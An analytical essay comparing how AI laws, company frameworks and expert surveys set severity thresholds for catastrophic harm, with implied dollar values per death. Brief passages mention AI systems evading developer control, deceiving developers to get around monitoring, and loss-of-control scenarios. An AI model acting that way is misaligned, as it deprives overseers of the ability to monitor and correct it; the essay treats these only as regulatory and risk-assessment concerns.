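A developer that knows how much its model adds to a risk still has to decide whether the harm would be bad enough to act on. Some companies and legislatures make this decision using a *severity threshold*, a single cutoff for counting a harm as severe or catastrophic. Each threshold in the table includes a number of people and a sum of money, and a harm only has to reach one of them.

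| Threshold | Date | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
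| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion of property damage or losses |
| A separate Illinois bill | Proposed | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | At least $1 billion of damage to rights in property |

California's definition appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's is identical, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same figures. The governor of Illinois signed it on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, 2026), and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a 2026 summary by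 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine). The last row comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*.

OpenAI has two thresholds because its documents have different purposes. It keeps the much higher one for its own work on the most serious risks. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with California's law, so it used the law's figures there. However, California counts deaths and serious injuries together, while the framework mentions only deaths. An accident that killed 30 people and seriously injured 30 more would cross California's threshold but not the framework's, although OpenAI gives the figures only as examples of what its definition includes.

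Google DeepMind's danger levels and Meta's tests, both described earlier, don't set a number of deaths or dollars. Neither does the EU's Code, which leaves developers to decide which risks are acceptable.

California's thresholds still apply to the largest developers, whatever their own frameworks contain. When the law was signed, it covered only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. All five have to explain how they manage risks above those thresholds.

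### Dollars per casualty

If a threshold's financial and human harms are equally bad, dividing the sum of money by the number of people gives an *implied exchange rate* in dollars per death or casualty.

| Threshold | Calculation | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| The separate Illinois bill | $1 billion ÷ 100 | $10 million per casualty |
| The three state laws | $1 billion ÷ 50 | $20 million per casualty |
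| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | $1 billion ÷ 50 | $20 million per death |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | $100 billion ÷ 1,000 | $100 million per casualty |

The $20 million in the state laws is higher than the $14.1 million per statistical life that HHS uses, but within the HHS range. OpenAI's $100 million is about seven times the HHS value.

That last figure is very rough because "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" only give orders of magnitude. If OpenAI means 9,000 people and $200 billion, the rate is about $22 million per person. If it means 2,000 people and $900 billion, the rate is $450 million. At the HHS value, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,100 deaths, which is also in the "thousands", so OpenAI's threshold is compatible with ordinary government practice.

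Injuries make even the precise figures harder to interpret. The state laws count a serious injury the same as a death, and California's doesn't define "serious injury". Suppose an incident kills 10 people and seriously injures 40, and each injury is a tenth as bad as a death. The 50 casualties are then as bad as 14 deaths, and equating them with $1 billion implies about $71 million per death.

It's also possible that nobody meant the two halves of the threshold to be equal. A school might phone parents whenever a child needs a doctor or breaks something worth more than $100, because parents would want a call in either case. It would be odd to conclude from this that the school values a child's health at $100.

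The choice of threshold can change which of two harms looks worse. Suppose a cyberattack costs $50 billion and kills nobody, while an outbreak kills 1,500 people and costs very little. Against California's threshold of $1 billion or 50 deaths, the attack is 50 times the threshold and the outbreak 30 times, so the attack looks worse. Against OpenAI's higher threshold, read as $100 billion or 1,000 deaths, the attack is half the threshold and the outbreak one and a half times, so the outbreak looks worse. The order changes because California's threshold equates one death with $20 million and OpenAI's equates one with $100 million, while the attack costs about $33 million for each death in the outbreak.

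### How California got from 100 to 50

In July 2025 the California bill still set the threshold at more than 100 people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of that version, defended the high threshold by saying that "only the most dire situations are captured". It didn't explain why 100 was the right number.

San Francisco Public Press reported that the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, at a hearing that every life is sacred and that she didn't know "where you'd get a hundred". An amendment on 5 September cut the number to 50. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said of the casualty threshold, "We had to pick a number." When the newspaper asked Wiener's staff to explain the amendments, a spokesperson said they were unable to answer.

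The official record doesn't explain why legislators lowered the casualty threshold. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. The list doesn't include the lower threshold, which made the bill broader. Wiener also didn't mention the change when he went through the main amendments at a hearing on 11 September, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

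Bauer-Kahan's objection is the most likely explanation, though nobody has confirmed it. Industry had asked for the opposite. At the July hearing, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce wanted the definition of catastrophic risk "simplified and narrowed", according to another transcript from CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

Since the $1 billion figure stayed the same, halving the number of casualties doubled the implied exchange rate from $10 million to $20 million per casualty. There is no sign that legislators meant to revise the value of a life. The HHS value falls between the two figures, so by that standard the draft gave deaths slightly too little weight relative to money and the final law gives them slightly too much.

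Lowering the threshold from more than 100 casualties to more than 50 affects only incidents with 51 to 100 casualties, but those may be a large share of the incidents above the lower threshold. If incidents become half as common each time the number of casualties doubles, halving the threshold doubles the number of incidents that qualify.

### Harms that never reach the line

A harm can cost far more than $1 billion and still fall outside the state laws. California's law covers a harm only if a frontier model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

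The list is narrower than it was in July, when it included models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". If human hackers direct an attack that causes $60 billion in damage and a model writes all their code, the attack probably doesn't count under the final law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a broader cyber category, which includes models that make human attackers more effective.

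The law also requires the harm to come from a single incident. Suppose an AI system acting on its own steals $500 from each of 4 million people. The thefts total $2 billion, but a company could argue that they are 4 million separate incidents. The July draft would have made this argument much harder because it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the final law says only "single incident".

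The same rule affects deaths that happen one at a time. At the September hearing, Wiener said that chatbots encouraging children to kill themselves "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". This harm seems unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk, since 60 such deaths in 60 families would hardly be a single incident.

**Property damage.** California defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which probably includes stolen money and data. It's less clear whether it includes lost production, which made up the vast majority of the roughly $2.5 billion that the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost the UK. If an AI system carried out a similar attack on its own, the incident might be well above or well below the threshold, depending on whether a court counted lost production as property.

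**Lost equity value.** A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage to property. The committee's September analysis lists this exclusion among the changes made for the bill's opponents. They had an obvious reason to want it, since the five companies the law covered were together worth nearly $5.7 trillion, and a 0.02% fall in that value would have exceeded $1 billion.

Excluding falls in share value also makes economic sense, as long as the law counts the losses that caused them. If every figure in the earlier example of the hacked factory were 20 times larger, the company would lose $800 million of output, spend $100 million on repairs and pay a $200 million ransom, and its shares would fall by $1.1 billion. The fall only reflects the other losses, which already total $1.1 billion, just above the threshold. But if a court decides that lost output isn't lost property, only the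 repairs and the ransom count, and they total $300 million, far below the threshold. The law would then leave out the $800 million of lost output, both as a direct loss and as part of the fall in share value.

Slow economic harm fails almost every part of the definition. In the earlier example of AI and wages, workers earned about $170 billion less in a year than they would have without AI. That is 170 times the dollar threshold, but future wages probably aren't property, no single incident caused the loss, and replacing workers with software isn't on the list of prohibited conduct. Legal Examiner's *Illinois' New AI Law Starts January 2027* similarly says that the Illinois reporting duty wouldn't cover the conduct alleged in a lawsuit that accuses Meta of using AI to choose whom to lay off.

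Epistemic harm also falls outside the threshold, which counts deaths, injuries and property damage. A lost election is none of these, and persuading voters is not among the listed activities.

The table applies two of the lines to the four invented cases.

| Case | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber (20 deaths, $60 billion) | Counts if the model acted without human oversight or evaded control, and over $1 billion of the loss is property | Too small |
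| Bio (40,000 deaths, $20 billion) | Counts if a model gave expert-level help with the pathogen | Counts |
| Economic ($1.5 trillion over five years) | Doesn't count | Large enough, but may be too slow |
| Epistemic (1 in 1,000 chance of permanently losing elections) | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The Economic case has by far the highest recorded cost, but California's definition excludes it. It meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which refers to "economic damage" of any kind and has no single-incident rule. But it may fail OpenAI's requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since the slump builds up over five years and a government might be able to end it.

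### Are the lines only triggers?

Defenders of these thresholds can reply that a legal threshold is meant to trigger certain duties, not to rank harms. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes developers' obligations in Illinois as "organized around the concept of 'catastrophic risk'". A California developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its assessments of them, and these duties are the same whether the risk is to 60 people or 6 million.

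A trigger should be easy to apply, and a crude number helps. A company can usually tell whether a scenario involves more than 50 casualties, but might argue for years about whether it would cause "serious societal harm". A shared number also lets a company write one framework for several states. The exact threshold doesn't matter for the largest disasters, because a pandemic that kills a million people exceeds every threshold in the table.

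The duties are also fairly light. At the July hearing, Wiener said, "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill." The penalty of up to $1 million is for breaches such as failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or not following the company's own framework, so a company could have to pay it when nobody has been hurt. San Francisco Public Press divides the maximum by 50 casualties to get $20,000 per life, which wrongly treats it as a penalty for the deaths themselves.

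Some duties don't depend on the 50-person threshold. Developers must report a loss of control over a frontier model that causes even one death or injury, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed.

It would therefore be unfair to read the laws as claiming that 50 casualties are exactly as bad as $1 billion. The defence is weaker for harms that no trigger covers, because legislators have still created a two-level ranking by dividing harms into those that developers must plan for and those they may ignore. Wiener's answer in July was that other bills deal with problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That is a good answer where such bills pass, but it doesn't help with a harm that no other law addresses.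 A reader who sees only the word "catastrophic" may also assume that everything left out is minor.

Because the law joins its two criteria with "or", it can also exclude an incident that almost anyone would call worse than one it includes. An incident that causes 51 serious injuries and no financial loss meets the threshold, but one that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property doesn't. A legislature could fix this by adding the two kinds of harm together. At the law's implied rate of $20 million per death, 40 deaths count as $800 million, which brings the total to $1.7 billion, well above the $1 billion threshold. But legislators would then have to state a price for a life openly, which they may prefer to avoid.

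The gap in the single-incident rule is easier to close. The law could keep its trigger for sudden disasters and add a second one for the total harm a model causes in a year through many similar incidents. The 4 million thefts would then count, without anyone having to decide how much a life is worth. Some of that harm would be hard to trace to a particular model, so the second trigger would need better records than the first.

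California's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions every year, including those of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the $1 billion threshold. That fixed threshold will shrink relative to the economy, and the $20 million per death it implies won't keep up with official values of a life. The Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life rose by 56% between 2012 and 2025. If the HHS value rises at the same pace, it will pass $20 million in about ten years, and the law will then give deaths too little weight by that standard instead of too much.

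The laws also set numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood, which they describe only as "foreseeable and material". One developer might decide that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic is material and another that it isn't, although both accept that the pandemic would far exceed the severity threshold. For rare disasters, this judgement will probably affect what companies do more than whether the threshold is 50 or 100 casualties.

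The trigger defence fits OpenAI's Preparedness Framework less well, because the framework's threshold is supposed to help set priorities. OpenAI set the bar high so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". OpenAI adds that its other safety work covers many less severe harms. But the framework determines which capabilities get the closest testing and the strictest safeguards, so the units in its definition affect where the company's effort goes.

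OpenAI doesn't apply those units very strictly. One of its three tracked categories is AI self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI warns in the framework that rapid progress could outpace oversight and make AI harder to control, but it doesn't explain how this would cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The exception seems reasonable, since losing control of AI could be disastrous even if nobody can quantify the harm. Permanently losing free elections could be disastrous in the same way, yet OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision that made self-improvement a category of its own.

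## Severity scales that combine many kinds of harm

A severity scale has several levels, each usually defined for several kinds of harm. If a level gives both a number of deaths and a sum of money, it implies an exchange rate between them, so a scale with five levels can imply five different prices for a death. Experts who rate risks with the scale use those prices, even if they disagree with them.

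### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. They considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons. Each expert rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

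For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming that companies and governments took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against AI risks. The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

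| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
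| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, up to extinction | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that nobody can end |

Level 3 begins at 1 casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 casualties or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per casualty. Level 5 begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. At the $14.1 million per death that HHS uses, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $14.1 trillion. A risk can therefore reach the top level far more easily through financial losses than through deaths.

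The researchers first started level 5 at $10 billion, which would have implied $10,000 per death. They raised this to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. But level 4 still ends at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level. The $60 billion Cyber loss and the $20 billion Bio loss both fall into this gap, and one panel member asked which level to choose for a loss of that size. The researchers acknowledge the gap and say that a sixth level would have made the survey more demanding. They could have closed it without adding a level by extending level 4 to $100 billion.

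Other columns are just as hard to match. A privacy breach that affects slightly more than a million people is level 4, the same level as half a million deaths. The researchers warn that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. Level 5 is also very wide, since it includes both a war that kills 2 million people and the extinction of humanity.

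### What the experts answered

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average level. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm, and "competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or countries to release unsafe systems.

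| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% even with the measures. Three of them are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

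These estimates are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. But at least one of the tournaments that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites for comparison defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, about a tenth of everyone alive. The Delphi threshold is 800 times lower, and financial losses alone can meet it. The difference may also reflect who answered. The researchers note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that worried people may be more likely to volunteer for such a survey.

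The researchers also report that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. That question implies $200 million per death, 2,000 times the rate at the top of the Delphi scale. Its financial threshold is twice as high as the one at the top of that scale and its death threshold is a thousand times lower, so similar probabilities are weak evidence that the two groups agree.

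### How the anchors may have shaped the answers

The descriptions that define each level are called *anchors*. In written comments, some experts reasoned directly from the dollar anchor. One calculated that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, that would count as catastrophic, even if the future was good overall. Experts commenting on false information, cyberattacks and fraud treated $20 billion a year, about 0.02% of world output, as the threshold for catastrophe, apparently by spreading $100 billion over the five years. The scale evidently let experts add up many small losses, which California's single-incident rule would exclude.

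The words and numbers in a cell can also conflict. Level 5 describes the financial harm as "economic collapse", but its $100 billion figure is only 0.3% of one year's US output. The slump in the Economic case costs three times that amount every year, so an expert who goes by the number would call it catastrophic, while one who goes by the words would not.

Some experts were also unsure which baseline to use. One asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. Another pointed out that cyberattacks already cost more each year than the catastrophic threshold. Many estimates of the total cost of cybercrime do exceed it, but they don't measure how much AI has added.

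The low dollar anchor could explain why every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and why inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even with pragmatic measures. It probably explains less about the high rankings of weapons and dangerous capabilities, which also ranked high in a separate question that didn't use the scale. That question had all the experts pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, power centralisation second with 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6%. The question is only a partial check, because it asked about concern rather than severity and experts also answered for risks outside their expertise.

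*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did not test how much the anchors affected the answers, though it warns that small changes to them could move individual risks across the 10% mark. Giving half the panel a scale on which catastrophe begins at $10 trillion would test this directly. If their estimates for unemployment were much lower but those for weapons were about the same, the dollar anchor would explain much of the unemployment result and little of the weapons result.

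A scale also measures a harm poorly when none of its categories covers that harm. One of the 24 risks was that people might mistreat AI systems capable of suffering, but none of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to AI systems. The researchers told experts to adapt the human rights category, which many found difficult. The researchers left the ratings for this risk out of the main charts and cautioned that a low score didn't mean the panel thought the risk unimportant.

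### Why levels can't simply be averaged

Levels like these are *ordinal*. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but the scale doesn't specify by how much. Averaging them assumes that every step is the same size. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 100 people, which is level 4. Another has an equal chance of killing one person (level 3) or a million (level 5, if that level starts at exactly a million). Both have an average level of 4, but the expected deaths are 100 for the first and about 500,000 for the second.

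Averaging appears to have affected the study's list of the most severe risks. False information ranks fifth by average level, and the risk that AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones is not in the top five. Yet the panel put the chance of catastrophe at about 17% for conflicting goals and about 14% for governance failure, compared with 12.8% for false information. False information must have ranked fifth because of the probability that experts put on the middle levels. If a catastrophe is at least ten times as bad as anything at level 4, conflicting goals would probably rank above false information by expected harm.

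The average level is still useful for comparing some risks. If two risks have the same chance of catastrophe, the one with more of its probability on level 4 rather than level 2 is worse, and its average is higher. But when levels differ by factors of a hundred or more, the top level usually dominates the expected harm, and the average gives it too little weight.

### Six levels with a price per death

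*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the steps by which an AI system could cause harm, then choose one of six levels for severity and one of nine for likelihood. The levels are deliberately broad because nobody can give precise probabilities for events that have never happened.

The severity levels start from deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues multiply successive Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, beginning with 21:

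- 21
- 21 × 34 = 714
- 21 × 34 × 55 = 39,270
- 21 × 34 × 55 × 89 = 3,495,030
- 21 × 34 × 55 × 89 × 144 = 503,284,320

Levels 2 to 6 begin at these values, rounded. The steps get larger because harm from AI can cascade through society. The researchers then converted deaths into equivalent amounts of other kinds of harm. The dollar values per death below follow from their figures.

| Level begins at | Deaths | Damage | Dollars per death | People out of work for at least a year |
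|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 300 |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | 6,000 |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | 200,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | 12 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | 15,000 |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 | Most people can't earn a living |

At four of the six levels, the price is $10 million per death, within the HHS range. The tenfold drop at level 4 looks like a missing zero, since changing $40 billion to $400 billion would restore the usual price. The examples support this, because Hurricane Katrina did well over $40 billion of damage but is listed at level 3. The 15,000 jobs at level 5 must also be a misprint, because level 4 has 12 million. The other levels equate one death with about 300 people out of work, and that ratio would give roughly a billion people at level 5.

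The drop at level 6 may be intentional. At $10 million each, 500 million deaths come to $5,000 trillion, about ten times the world's total wealth, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) puts at $487 trillion. Monetary damage can't go much beyond total wealth, while deaths can rise to the whole population, so the two columns can't keep the same exchange rate at every level.

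The apparent misprint at level 4 changes how the invented cases rank. With the printed figure, the Cyber, Bio and Economic cases are all at level 4. If the figure is $400 billion, only Cyber drops to level 3.

### Taking the highest level

In the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, an assessor chooses a severity and a likelihood for each scenario, then looks up the pair in a *risk matrix*, a grid that gives each combination a risk level from 0 to 9. An AI system usually has many scenarios in each area, and the report card shows only the highest risk level among them. The researchers chose this rule so that harmless scenarios would not lower the reported risk of a dangerous one. If a model has one scenario at level 9 and nine at level 1, the average is 1.8, and a reader who saw only the average might miss the level 9 scenario.

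*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines an outcome as catastrophic if it reaches the top level for any one kind of harm: a million deaths, $100 billion, or severe intangible harms.

Using the highest level ignores every harm rated below it. An outbreak that kills 50,000 people gets the same level as one that kills 50,000, bankrupts the hospitals and brings down the government, unless one of the additional harms reaches a higher level by itself. The column whose anchors are easiest to reach also tends to determine the overall level. On the Delphi scale, that will often be the financial column.

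The highest estimated level also tends to rise with the number of scenarios assessed. Suppose every estimate has a 10% chance of being one level too high, the true levels are all the same, and the errors are independent. A risk with one scenario has a 10% chance of an inflated result, but a risk with ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A team that studies cyberattacks in great detail and writes only two scenarios about manipulation may conclude that cyberattacks are worse for this reason alone. Wisakanto and colleagues also tell teams to use the highest well-justified estimate when assessors still disagree after discussion. This is sensible if underestimates are the main danger, but it raises results further.

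A matrix avoids multiplying the level numbers, which would make little sense. Each step in likelihood is a factor of 10, while the steps in severity grow from about 20 to about 140. Moving up one level of severity and down one level of likelihood therefore raises the expected deaths every time:

| Severity level | Deaths | Chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 700 | 1 in 100 | 7 |
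| 4 | 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 40 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 1 in 10,000 | 350 |
| 6 | 500 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 |

An analyst who added the two level numbers would give all five rows the same score.

Even a carefully designed matrix can put two risks in the wrong order, because each cell covers a wide range. Suppose one risk has a 9% chance of killing 3.4 million people, and another has a 1.1% chance of killing 3.6 million. Both fall in the same likelihood level, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The second risk is one severity level higher, so any sensible matrix will rate it at least as high as the first. But its expected death toll is about 40,000, compared with 306,000 for the first. Assessors can use the matrix to find risks that need a closer look, then compare those risks using the estimates behind the levels.

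### A logarithmic scale from 0 to 100

Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to distinguish minor AI malfunctions from disasters in which people lose control of AI. They searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to put a dollar figure on. They then converted the dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

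The logarithm (log₁₀) of a number is the power of 10 that equals it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. On this scale, a $1 loss scores 0 and a $550 trillion loss scores 100, and each additional point multiplies the loss by about 1.4. Stix and colleagues used logarithms because the losses in their scenarios differ so widely that most would be crowded near zero on an ordinary scale. They acknowledge that the units are arbitrary.

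The table compares an ordinary scale with two logarithmic ones. The first loss is the threshold above which Stix and colleagues treat an event as nationally significant for the United States. They set it by adjusting a 2011 figure for inflation. The $30 billion event is only an example, and the rest are outcomes they estimated.

| Event | Loss | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic, $1 = 0 | Logarithmic, $1 billion = 0 |
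|---|---|---|---|---|
| National-level event | $1.4 billion | 0.0003 | 62 | 3 |
| Theft by an AI system | $3 billion | 0.0005 | 64 | 8 |
| Example | $30 billion | 0.005 | 71 | 26 |
| Slump like the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 3 | 90 | 74 |
| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of people | $120 trillion | 22 | 96 | 88 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Moving the scale's zero from $1 to $1 billion lowers the score of a $30 billion event from 71 to 26. The events stay in the same order, but the distances between their scores change. With zero at $1, more than 60 points of the scale cover losses too small to be nationally significant, so every scenario in the study looks fairly severe. A logarithmic scale has no natural zero point because it can't include a loss of $0.

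Logarithms also compress the top of the scale. Going from a $3 billion loss to a $30 billion one adds about 7 points in the original version. Going from a pandemic that kills about 30% of humanity to one that kills everyone adds only about 4, even though billions more people die and nobody is left to recover. Anyone who reads the scores as amounts of harm would conclude that the first change adds more harm.

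Average scores are misleading too. If an AI system is equally likely to steal $3 billion or to cause extinction, the average score is 82, which corresponds to a loss of about $1.3 trillion, but the expected loss is about $272 trillion, more than 200 times as much. The Delphi levels have a similar problem. Most of their financial boundaries are each 100 times the one before, so the average level is roughly an average of logarithms.

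The dollar figures behind the scores are measured in different ways. For a pandemic like COVID-19, Stix and colleagues use estimates of its economic cost, $14.4 trillion. For the much deadlier pandemic, they count deaths at $50,000 each, a value from the legal scholar Richard Posner that is less than a two-hundredth of the HHS figure. Their extinction estimate is the average of Posner's $600 trillion and the world's total wealth. Valuing the deaths of 8 billion people at the HHS figure would give about $113,000 trillion, which scores 116 on a scale designed to end at 100.

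In one scenario, an email assistant slowly makes people more anxious and distrustful of each other. Stix and colleagues assume that an additional 1% of American adults develop an anxiety disorder and multiply that number of people by $2,305 each in medical costs, which gives $6.3 billion a year. This estimate includes the cost of treating the anxiety but not the anxiety itself or the loss of trust, so the same harm would look less severe if treatment were cheaper.

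The original graph has a second axis for persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. But Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both axes, reasoning that disasters tend to cost more when they last longer. That is often true, but using one estimate for both means the second axis adds no information. A $60 billion blackout that ends in a week and a $60 billion harm that nobody can stop would get the same persistence score. Stix and colleagues accept that money may not be the best measure and suggest that later work could use health or well-being instead.

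### The same cases on three scales

The table applies all three scales to the invented cases. It assumes the corrected $400 billion line for Wisakanto and colleagues and adds $50,000 per death to the costs for the Apollo score.

| Case | Delphi scale (1–5) | Wisakanto and colleagues (1–6) | Apollo score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (20 deaths, $60 billion) | Between 4 and 5 | 3 | 73 |
| Bio (40,000 deaths, $20 billion) | Between 4 and 5 | 4 | 70 |
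| Economic ($1.5 trillion over five years) | 5 | 4 | 83 |
| Epistemic (1 in 1,000 chance of permanently losing elections) | 4 if elections end, otherwise perhaps 2 | No matching row | No score without a price |

Cyber and Bio tie on the first scale, Bio is worse on the second, and Cyber is worse on the third. The last two rankings differ because the scales put different dollar values on a death. At $10 million per death, Bio's 40,000 deaths outweigh its financial cost many times over, but at $50,000 they add only $2 billion. With the HHS value, Bio's Apollo score would rise from 70 to 80 and Cyber's would stay at 73.

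Only the Delphi scale covers the Epistemic case, because it describes damage to democracy in words. This is an advantage of scales with several columns, even if nobody can show that an authoritarian takeover belongs at the same severity level as a particular number of deaths.

### Experts need some anchor

Asking experts for severity ratings without anchors would be a mistaken response to these problems. One person might call 50 deaths severe and another might reserve the word for a million, so their ratings could differ even if they expected the same events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that comparing such different harms required a common scale, and that the one it used was the best that could be found. It also let experts spread their answers over several levels, which preserves more information than a single rating.

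Imperfect anchors distort a comparison less when the risks cause similar kinds of harm. If two types of cyberattack both cause mainly financial losses, setting the price per death far too low will hardly affect their ranking. The same error matters much more when comparing unemployment with engineered disease.

Some faults are easy to repair. Designers can close gaps between levels, use the same exchange rate between kinds of harm at as many levels as possible, and specify whether losses from separate events add up. They can also split the top level so that a disaster with a million deaths and human extinction no longer get the same rating. But even people who agree on an exchange rate have to decide where each level begins.

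If the Delphi researchers wanted the top level to imply $10 million per death, they could keep the threshold of 1 million deaths and raise the financial threshold to $10 trillion, or keep the threshold of $100 billion and lower the number of deaths to 10,000. Assuming level 4 extends up to the new thresholds, the first change puts the Cyber, Bio and Economic cases all at level 4, while the second puts Bio and Economic at level 5 and leaves Cyber at 4. Both versions value a death at the same amount, and neither is obviously better. Experts can make this choice matter less by recording the deaths and dollars they had in mind along with the level, so that readers who prefer different thresholds can sort the harms again. Wisakanto and colleagues already ask assessors to record their reasoning in this way.

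## One number or several, and how the order changes

Governments compared different kinds of disasters long before anyone designed a scale for AI harms, because the same planners have to prepare for floods, epidemics and blackouts. Britain scores a disaster by its worst consequences, the Netherlands uses 18 criteria, and Switzerland converts everything into money. In 2011, the United States reported several measures side by side.

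### Britain: the worst consequences set the score

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a wider assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials assess each risk in four steps:

1. They describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes.
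2. They consider its effects on human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment.
3. They score the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe of these effects.
4. They score the likelihood from 1 to 5 and plot both scores on a grid.

The most severe effects determine the score, so new evidence about one kind of effect can change it. In the 2026 edition, water infrastructure failure rose to level 5 because further analysis had shown much greater effects on essential services.

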